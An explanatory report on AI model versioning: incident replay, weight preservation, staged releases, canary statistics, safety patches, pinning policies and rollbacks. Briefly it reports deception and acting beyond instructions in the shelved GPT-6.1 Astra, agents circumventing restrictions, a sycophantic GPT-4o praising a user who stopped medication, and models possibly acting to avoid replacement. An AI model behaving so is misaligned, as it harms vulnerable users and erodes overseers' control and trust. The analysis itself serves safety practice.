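On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the configuration change.

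The third fault can be traced to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler moved some operations to 32-bit, so different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

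Anthropic confirmed this fault on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. User reports later suggested that Opus 3 was also affected, and Anthropic reversed the change there on September 12. Anthropic investigated Sonnet 4 extensively but could not reproduce the fault, and reversed the change on that model as a precaution. The bug's behavior depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

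Replaying the affected conversations on a healthy server would probably have produced normal answers in all three cases. That would have been evidence that the weights were not at fault, but would not have identified the cause. Scoring the logged answers with the stored checkpoint might have exposed the second fault quickly, because a Thai word in an English answer would have had almost no probability. An investigator would have needed a record of which server answered to diagnose the misrouting, and a record of the batch size to diagnose the compiler bug.

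Internal privacy controls also limited when Anthropic's engineers could read users' interactions, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the cases they needed to reproduce. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

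Outsiders learned of the faults in stages. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, reported two issues and described both as resolved. On September 12 it added Opus 3 to the affected models. The postmortem of September 17 described three faults and reported that the routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud only on September 16 and was still being rolled out on Amazon's.

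Anthropic switched to exact top-k, promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on live systems, and said it would build tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Hacker News commenter Mike Hearn, who objected to the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of individual pieces of code). His criticism is fair for the third fault, because a test comparing approximate with exact top-k at many batch sizes might well have caught it. That test would not have caught the misrouting, which arose from how traffic moved between servers.

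### When the tools and websites have changed

A model's inputs include whatever its tools returned, and those results may differ now if a shop's stock, a web page or a software package has changed since the incident. The usual solution is record and replay, which *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes as rerunning a program and feeding in the logged unpredictable inputs at the points where they originally arrived. The replayed agent then sees the web page as it was during the incident.

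Replaying a log works only while the agent repeats its original actions. If the original agent opened three pages and a resampled one opens a fourth, the log doesn't contain that page. The investigator can stop there and count only the agent's next action, as Anthropic did in most of its comparisons between models. This avoids inventing data but reveals little about what would have happened later. For longer runs, Anthropic had a Claude model make up the tool results, and warns that these may not match the real environment. Shah uses mock tools and excludes real ones with side effects, because each resampled run could otherwise issue a real refund, for example.

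Restoring a tool's earlier state is difficult. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded actions from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. They made no new calls to a language model, so every difference came from the environment or the replay. With the declared settings and seed, 42 of the 71 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, the number rose to 68.

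Most of the gap was unimportant and came largely from differences in text about when login tokens expired. When compared on only the database and the verdict, the two methods reproduced 66 and 70 runs. A strict comparison of text can therefore reject a replay that reached the right final state. With a live agent, though, different text could have led to different actions.

A replay can also pass every check and still be wrong. In one run with 20 logins, both methods passed, but one had produced the same login token each time, as in the original log, while the other had produced 20 different ones. Liu and Lu then added a step that logged out and tried to reuse the first token. The app rejected it in one replay and accepted it in the other. This is only one case, and the researchers chose the extra step to expose the difference. Still, investigators who want to see what an agent would have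 done next face the same risk, because they also continue past the end of the log.

### Who keeps old weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model that goes into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons were mainly research, possible model welfare, the interests of users who value old models, and the risk that a model might act badly to avoid replacement. Keeping the weights would also help incident investigation, though Anthropic did not give this as a reason.

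The commitment to preserve model weights does not fully ensure that incidents can be replayed. One of the four 2026 security incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in an evaluation, and the commitment may not cover checkpoints used only for testing, because it applies to models that are publicly released or in significant internal use. It also covers only weights. Running weights saved in 2025 may require compiled code and chips that are no longer in use, and all three of the 2025 faults were in that part of the system.

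Storing old weights is much cheaper than serving them. Anthropic still retires models because, it explains, the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use that model and others can request API access, but the company makes no such promise for its other models. An investigator needs only temporary access to a retired model, which costs far less than serving it to the public.

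Public information about other developers' archives is scarce. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". Anyone can archive an open-weight model by keeping a copy. For closed models, replay depends on the developer, as the Hugging Face investigation shows. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues could not query, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had the agents' reasoning and messages but could not resample any of that model's decisions.

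METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also asks for complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing the events, and for access to staff and to searches of the training data. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access when releasing the weights or internal code would be too risky.

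### If the weights were changing at the time

With frozen weights, the archive needs one copy per release. If a model learns in service, its operator has to save the weights repeatedly to have any chance of recovering the ones that caused an incident. For weights that take one byte each, the storage is easy to calculate:

| What the operator saves | One snapshot | Daily snapshots for a year |
|---|---|---|
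| A shared model with a trillion weights | 1 TB | 365 TB |
| Personal weights of 100 MB for each of a million users | 100 TB | 36,500 TB |

At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing a full year of the shared model's snapshots would cost about $7,300 a month, which is trivial for a large developer. Storing the personal weights would cost about $730,000 a month, which might be affordable but is not negligible. If the shared model updated every minute and its operator saved every version, a year of snapshots would take up over 500,000 TB.

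If the weights change more than once a day, a daily snapshot only approximates the version that gave a particular answer. To recover the version that answered at 3:40 in the afternoon, the operator could start from the morning's copy and apply, in order, the updates made before that time. This requires storing either each update or the training data, settings and random seeds needed to recreate it. Repeating the training could produce slightly different weights because of rounding differences. Storing the updates is simpler, and takes little space if each one changes only a small part of the model.

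Regular snapshots help an investigator find when a model started giving harmful replies. The investigator can test the snapshot from the middle of the year, rule out half the year and repeat. With 365 snapshots, this takes at most nine rounds, or 9,000 replies at 1,000 per round. The search is reliable only if the behavior appeared once and then persisted. If it grew a little each week, no single update is responsible, and a test of 1,000 replies may not detect the early stages. The investigator also has to keep learning turned off during these tests.

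Once the investigator has found the update, they may still need to determine whether other people's conversations in its training data caused the harm. They could again change one part at a time, retraining from the preceding snapshot without the suspected conversations to see whether the behavior disappears. This requires the operator to have kept the conversations, perhaps long after their usual deletion date. Personal weights can also contain traces of what the user told the model, so if the user asks the operator to delete everything it has learned about them, the operator may also have to delete the only copy of the model that gave the harmful reply.

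## Version pinning, regression tests and staged release

An investigation starts after a model has done harm. Software companies try to catch bad versions earlier by testing each change, releasing it to a few users first, and letting customers stay on the old version for a while. AI developers have borrowed these practices, but some of the practices rely on properties of code that weights lack.

### What carries over from software

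Nobody can read the difference between two checkpoints and predict its effect, as programmers often can with a code change, because it consists of billions of small changes to the weights. Tests therefore have to catch many of the problems that code review would catch in software. They also have to cover behavior the update was not meant to affect, since Usama and Qadir found that even narrow training can change answers elsewhere.

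Promises of compatibility are also weaker for models than for ordinary software, where customers can often tell from a version number whether an upgrade might break their programs. OpenAI's API reference, in a copy hosted by Apidog, counts changes in how a model responds to prompts as backwards-compatible. The same system message may work differently after a customer moves from one dated version of GPT-4o to the next. This policy is reasonable, because a stricter one would make it almost impossible to replace a model, but customers have to check for themselves whether their applications still work.

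Software release practices that treat the program as a black box carry over well to models. Developers can give each checkpoint a version number and a hash, keep the old one, and release the new one to 1% of users without understanding what any of the weights do.

### The steps of a staged release

A full staged release has eight steps, though developers often skip or combine some of them:

1. **Fixed candidate.** The team stops training and records the checkpoint's hash and the rest of the configuration. Any later change creates a new candidate.
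2. **Offline tests.** Engineers run capability, safety and regression tests on stored prompts, with no users involved.
3. **Launch-blocking criteria.** The team compares the results with limits it set before seeing them, such as a maximum fall in the refusal rate for weapons requests. A candidate that breaks a limit does not go out.
4. **Shadow traffic.** The service sends copies of live requests to the candidate, but users see only the current model's answers.
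5. **Canary.** A small random group of users gets the candidate while engineers look for serious failures.
6. **A/B test.** Larger random groups get the old and new versions, to find out whether the new one is actually better.
7. **Gradual rollout.** The share of users on the new version rises in stages.
8. **Monitoring with a stopping rule.** From the canary onward, the team halts the release if failures pass a limit set in advance.

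The order matters because each step exposes more people to the candidate than the one before, so cheap tests should come first.

The candidate has to stay fixed because retesting changed versions gives a bad model more chances to pass. Suppose an unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the team makes ten small changes that don't fix the problem and tests each version independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9^10). Training on the failed test cases is worse, since the model may learn those cases and little else. Using new test cases for each candidate reduces this second problem.

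Shadow traffic works better for single questions than for long conversations. A user's second message responds to the current model's first answer, so the test can't show how a full conversation with the candidate would go. If a shadow copy of an agent used real tools, every email would go out twice, so engineers have to simulate the tools. OpenAI's simulations of deployment have the same two limits.

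Developers often don't choose the early users of a new model at random. In July 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol to eligible paid plans but not to free users. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration had asked the month before for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, because of security concerns. Both approaches limit how many people can misuse a new model at first, but they don't give a clean comparison with the old model, because paying subscribers and approved customers make different requests from everyone else.

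OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes an earlier stage of internal deployment, in which the company tests alignment and closely monitors the model's behavior. A company's staff are even less typical of users overall than its subscribers are, but the company can monitor staff use more closely and end the deployment more quickly.

### How many conversations a canary needs

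Suppose the current model fails seriously in 1 conversation per 1,000, and the team wants to notice if the candidate fails in 2. The usual approximation for the number of conversations needed in each group, or arm, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real doubling four times out of five. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002,

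n ≈ 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

The candidate would produce about 47 failures and the current model about 23 or 24.

For a large service this is very little traffic, but the number grows quickly as failures become rarer. The last column below assumes a service with 10 million conversations a day, 1% of which go to the canary and another 1% to a comparison group:

| Failure rate that doubles | Conversations per arm | Time needed |
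|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | About half an hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | Under 6 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 24 days |
| 1 in a million | 23.5 million | About 8 months |

A canary release can therefore catch a common failure on the first day, but the developer will probably replace the model before finishing the comparison for a one-in-a-million failure.

These figures assume that somebody can recognize every failure. No team will read 47,000 conversations, so they have to rely on an automated grader, which will make mistakes. If the grader catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, the team has to distinguish between flag rates of about 1.1% and 1.2%. That takes roughly 182,000 conversations per arm, nearly eight times as many. Improving the grader may save more time than enlarging the canary. Conversations by the same user also tend to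 resemble one another, which further increases the number of conversations needed.

The stopping rule must account for repeated checks. A team that checks the results ten times during the canary, and stops whenever the difference passes the 5% significance threshold, will halt about 19% of releases that are no worse than the current model. Statisticians solve this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. But waiting for statistical significance makes no sense for the worst failures. One confirmed case of real help with a biological weapon is reason enough to stop, and halting a good release by mistake delays it by only a few days.

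### When a better average hides regressions

Suppose an update fixes 8% of test cases and breaks 5%. On 1,000 cases, a model that got 700 right now gets 730 right. The developer can truthfully report a three-point improvement, but the model now fails 50 cases it used to pass. Most users will hardly notice if those failures are spread evenly, but if they all fall in one small category, such as questions about tenancy law, a company that built its product on that category may find the new version useless.

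Some of the 50 newly wrong answers may be due to chance. If rerunning the old model also turns 30 of its right answers wrong, the update probably caused only about 20 of the 50.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how updates to an AI system affect the people who work with it. These people learn when to trust the system, so an update that introduces mistakes in familiar cases can make the human and the AI perform worse together, even if the AI alone has become more accurate. Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, the score is 650 out of 700, or 93%.

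Developers can train a new model for compatibility with the old one. *Positive-Congruent Training*, from 2021, calls newly broken cases "negative flips" and reduces them by making the new model imitate the old one most strongly where the old one was right. Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues applied the idea to language models in the 2024 paper *MUSCLE*. They trained a small compatibility add-on that cut negative flips by up to 40% when moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2. In the example, a 40% cut would reduce the broken cases from 50 to 30, so regression tests would still be needed.

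For safety, each kind of failure should have its own launch-blocking limit, so that better coding can't compensate for weaker refusals. Separate limits also produce more false alarms. If each of 40 independent tests wrongly fails a good candidate 5% of the time, that candidate has an 87% chance of failing at least one. The team can rerun a failed test on fresh prompts, provided it decided on that procedure beforehand and doesn't keep repeating the test until the candidate passes.

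### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its original instructions without asking for further directions.

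*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. The two may well be closely linked. An agent that keeps trying when blocked will finish more tasks and also get around more deliberate restrictions, and a single score for completed tasks would have counted both as progress.

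The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercially important model shortly before its launch. It is weaker evidence of how many bad candidates such tests miss. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had passed its tests. OpenAI also both ran the tests and decided what counted as passing. To judge how reliable the tests are, outsiders would need to know how often the tests stop a candidate and how often serious problems appear in candidates that pass.

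Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove the risk of using it internally. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe in both settings.

### Small safety patches between releases

Software companies fix urgent flaws with small patches instead of waiting for the next full version. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to do the same for language models. Their patch leaves the weights frozen and adds a learned prefix of 50 artificial tokens, which the host places before every input. These tokens don't have to correspond to pieces of text, so training can set them to any numbers that steer the model in the desired direction.

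To make the patch, the researchers need a safer model to imitate. They first train the prefix to reproduce the safer model's answers. Then they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, to prefer the safer one. For Llama-2-7B, the patch has about 200,000 parameters, or 0.003% of the model's total. It reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for an adapter (a set of small additions inside the network) with about 200 times as many parameters. The patch slowed the model by 2.5%, while the adapter slowed it by 24%.

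For a single flaw this is an attractive alternative to a full release, because the host can remove the patch and get the old model back exactly. The difficulty begins with the second flaw. The researchers made one patch against toxic language and then tried several ways of adding protection against gender bias:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate | Gender bias score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
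| No patch | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | 0.70 |
| Same patch, then trained on bias | 58% | 0.03 |
| Second patch stacked on the first | 83% | 0.15 |
| Two separate patches averaged | 100% | 0.60 |

Every method weakened the protection against toxicity, and averaging removed it completely. In the stacked version, the first patch was unchanged but much less effective once another patch followed it. Freezing a component does not preserve its effect if something else in the configuration changes.

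Arif and colleagues recommend training the same patch on both problems and mixing in examples of the first problem, a technique called replay. Replay helped with bias and fluency, but the toxic rate was 58% with or without it. Their conclusion that simple concatenation can combine patches is hard to reconcile with the 83%. The experiment covers only one small model and two risks, in one order, so other combinations may work better. For now, a developer who adds a second patch should repeat every test that the first one had to pass. After five or six patches, that may be as much work as testing a new release.

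### Pinned names and moving names

Staged release protects the developer's users as a group. Each customer also needs to know when the model behind their product changes, and providers have not always told them. *Did the Model Change?*, by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, compared commercial machine-learning services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others in 2020 and 2021. It reported significant shifts in 12 of 36 cases, and some services had become less accurate.

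In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen and two colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's answers to coding problems that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the newer version had mostly added formatting marks around its code, so the study showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. They were right about ability, but if a company had fed the answers straight into another program, its product would still have broken.

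A pinned version protects customers from this kind of surprise for as long as the provider keeps it running. By late 2026, the three largest American providers had quite different policies:

| Service | Names that stay fixed | Names that move | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | "Latest" names, such as gpt-5.1-chat-latest | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
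| Anthropic | Every full model ID | Short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Google's Gemini API | "Stable" names, such as gemini-3.6-flash | "Latest" names, such as gemini-flash-latest | At least 2 weeks for previews; about 4 weeks in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sometimes go to a newer model |

OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline when safety or compliance requires one. Its dated snapshots are also less common than they used to be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots let customers lock in a specific version, but the only name it lists is the undated "gpt-6-astra". A customer can't tell from that name whether the model it refers to will stay the same. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name.

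Pinning to a fixed model name only postpones the change. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to be shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two months after the notice. Customers who stay pinned until a model is shut down then face many changes at once. For example, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027 and recommends a model from the GPT-6 generation as its replacement.

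Both companies advise customers to test the replacement model before switching. OpenAI suggests running representative requests on both models and comparing outputs, latency and cost before moving live traffic. Customers need somewhere to keep those tests. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tool to close on November 30, 2026, and directed users to another product, Promptfoo. Customers also need enough time, since the survey Marshall reported found that swapping a model often takes weeks of extra engineering. Six months is enough, and 60 days probably is too, but two weeks is not.

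Google's approach gives the least protection. Google says that stable models "usually don't change" and recommends them for most production applications. But on October 8, 2026, it began sending requests for the stable Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after 3.7's general release. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, despite several breaking changes in how programs must call it. Google will also redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, starting on December 15. It announced that change two weeks in advance and warned that the replacement can take longer and use more tokens on complex tasks.

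Rerouting keeps applications running, which matters to a shop whose chatbot would otherwise stop working overnight. An error message is safer for anyone who relies on test results, because someone must then choose and test a new model. Google has taken this approach on its cloud platform, whose documentation stated in May 2026 that requests for retired models typically return an error. The best policy would let each customer choose between rerouting and an error.

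Rerouting can also mislead researchers. Someone who tested Gemini 3.7 Flash in September and repeated the test under the same name in November would have measured Gemini 3.8 Flash the second time. Unless they had read the release notes, they might have attributed the difference to noise, or reported that a model with fixed weights had drifted.

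## Reverting a bad release and what a rollback cannot undo

When a bad version gets through every stage of a release, the developer can return users to the previous one, provided it still exists and runs. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

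According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Engineers typically test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. Training includes reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

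Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply to a bad business plan 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the new signal has 20% of the total weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If a second new signal with the same scores takes another 20%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Engineers who tested either new signal alone would not see the problem.

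*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose among the candidates. It made many versions, kept a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests, and compared those in A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline tests also generally looked good. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and its launch-blocking safety tests focused on harm by malicious users.

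The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone were uneasy about HH because they thought it did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI launched it anyway because of its good A/B test results, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints about flattery started at once. Some replies were much worse than flattery, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites one that praised a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the bad behavior without changing the weights. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users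 got the old version back first, while paying subscribers were still waiting on Tuesday.

Fixed weights did not make the tests adequate. The A/B tests measured whether people liked the replies, which they did, and a larger canary test would only have confirmed this more precisely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) argues that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had used the model. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavior problems even when the metrics are good. This is sensible, but one case in which the testers were right doesn't show how often acting on their unease would hold back a good model.

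The weights may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

Recovery was fast because OpenAI had stored the earlier version. The company had released only five major updates in almost a year, so training and testing a corrected model would probably have taken much longer than a day.

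### What a rollback needs

Keeping the old weights is easy, but a rollback also needs a serving stack that can run them and a harness that suits them. A system prompt that engineers have rewritten for the new model can make the old one worse, and the old software may be unable to read memories that the new software saved. The safest option is to restore the whole configuration that evaluators tested with the old weights, but this can also bring back a security hole that engineers have since fixed. In that case, the team has to keep the fix and test the combination, preferably before an emergency.

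The developer also needs spare computing capacity. If a service has 10,000 servers and needs 9,000 of them to handle its traffic, engineers can take 1,000 at a time out of service to load the old model and check that it works. At two hours per batch, the rollback takes 20 hours. If traffic needed only 5,000 servers, two batches would be enough, and the rollback would take four hours. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for its 24-hour rollback, saying it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A rollback is easier during a gradual rollout, because many servers still run the old version.

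Someone must also decide to roll the model back. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding to dangers discovered after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend that developers set triggers for action in advance, decide who has the authority to restrict a model, and arrange fallback options for customers. They warn that companies have financial, legal and reputational reasons to hesitate, and that a company that withdraws a model may fall behind less cautious rivals.

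The choice of rollback trigger matters as much as having one. A trigger based on usage would have favored keeping HH, since people returned to it more often. OpenAI instead spent two days watching early use, internal signals and user feedback before it acted. That was quick enough for a problem that users could easily recognize, but a subtle increase in insecure code might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

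Sometimes no earlier version is safe, for example because users have found a way to get dangerous capabilities out of several generations of a model. The developer can then shut the model down completely, but O'Brien and colleagues also list four other kinds of correction: blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features and prohibiting certain uses. In one of their scenarios, a company discovers that hostile groups are running agents on its model. It restores an hourly limit on prompts for most customers but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy companies.

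### What remains after the old version returns

A rollback cannot undo the replies users have already received. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback. In a sample taken after the release of GPT-5, the company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, 500 million users would include 350,000 people for whom a few days of uncritical agreement could be dangerous. The sample doesn't show that the chatbot caused these signs, but it suggests how many vulnerable people a short-lived fault can reach. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed users that they had received sycophantic replies. Someone who stopped taking medication on the model's advice may never see a public blog post.

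Some outputs have effects that outlast the conversation. If a bad version of a coding assistant writes insecure code for a week, the code stays in customers' products after the rollback. If an agent has sent emails or paid refunds, restoring its old weights will not reverse those actions. To find and repair the damage, the operator needs logs that record which version produced each output or action.

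The bad version can also keep influencing the restored one through saved memories and old conversations. If the bad version saved a memory that the user's business plan is brilliant, the restored model will read it in every later session. If the user reopens an old conversation, the model sees the earlier flattery in its context and may continue in the same style. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Labeling each memory with the version that wrote it would let an operator review or remove those from the bad period. Ratings from that period need the same treatment, or they could train the next model to flatter.

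The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to switch to it, but can't recall the copies people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models whose developers control access, because they consider most of its restrictions unenforceable on other models.

A rollback also disrupts customers who have adapted to the new version, more so the longer the fault goes unnoticed. This hardly mattered for HH, which was the default for only a few days. After six months, customers would have rewritten their prompts for the new model and perhaps fine-tuned it, and going back would break their products much as an upgrade does.

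The old version may have the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was itself sycophantic. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They do not tie these cases to one version, so the cases can't show how much harm going back further would have prevented, but they are a reason to keep investigating after a rollback.

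### When users want to keep the old version

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that there was no notice period. Protests under the hashtag #Keep4o led Altman to promise the next day that GPT-4o would return.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT |
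| August 8, 2025 | Altman says it will return for Plus subscribers |
| August 12, 2025 | It is back by default for all paying users |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT, with an exception for some business and education customers |
| February 17, 2026 | OpenAI removes "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API |
| April 3, 2026 | The exception ends |
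| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the first API snapshot |
| January 14, 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of the remaining two dated snapshots of the main model |

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. In about 13% of them, users said they depended on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and in about 27% they described being emotionally attached to it. One creative professional called losing the model without notice a huge blow to business. Many users also objected to having no choice, and posts that described the change as forced were more likely to include demands about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why some people protested than of how many users agreed.

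The movement lasted well beyond that week. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu also describes a partial withdrawal during that period. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Switching keeps a popular model available while limiting its most dangerous use, but users who chose GPT-4o for emotional conversations lost it in those conversations.

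OpenAI (2026) explained the final retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts free users, who could not select the model, it understates demand among those who could. In August, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal, but ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice. Customers using "chatgpt-4o-latest" got three months, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The last dated snapshots also have three months' notice, half of what OpenAI now normally promises for generally available models.

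Days before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to rebuild it. The API could not fully replace ChatGPT's model because OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o versions. Wu notes that the newest fixed snapshot is from November 2024. Once the alias that pointed to the latest version was gone, customers had no public way to return to the versions many of them had used in 2025.

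In October 2026, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models without the training data or methods, as 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports. OpenAI would then avoid the cost of serving them, which is an obstacle to keeping models available. In August 2025, VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.5 stayed limited to Pro users because it used so much GPU capacity. But OpenAI could no longer withdraw a model after publishing its weights. This is a serious drawback for GPT-4o, since OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over it, and the warmth that some users wanted to preserve is hard to separate from the behavior OpenAI was trying to reduce.

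Users have shown similar loyalty to models other than GPT-4o. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports similar complaints in November 2026 from users who considered GPT-6.2 inferior. A developer that needs to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons should therefore expect pressure to bring it back. Offering a tested alternative and explaining the withdrawal might reduce that pressure, but some users will object however good the replacement is.

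### Going back when the model has kept learning

If a model keeps learning after deployment, a rollback also discards everything it has learned since the restored version was saved. OpenAI faced a mild form of this problem when it chose GG over an older version. Every rollback of a learning model would remove useful facts along with bad habits, because the model acquires both over the same period.

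Choosing the state to restore is also harder, because gradual drift has no release date like the one that told OpenAI which version came before HH. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests at first, and the rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. By the sample-size formula for canary tests, a developer who compares 1,000 fresh prompts a day with an equally large original sample has an 80% chance of detecting the drop on a given day only once it reaches about 1.7 points. The drop reaches that size after 17 days, when the refusal rate is 97.3%. Going back ten days restores the rate to 98.3%, and only going back all 17 restores the original 99%. The developer has to decide how much learning to give up to recover more safety.

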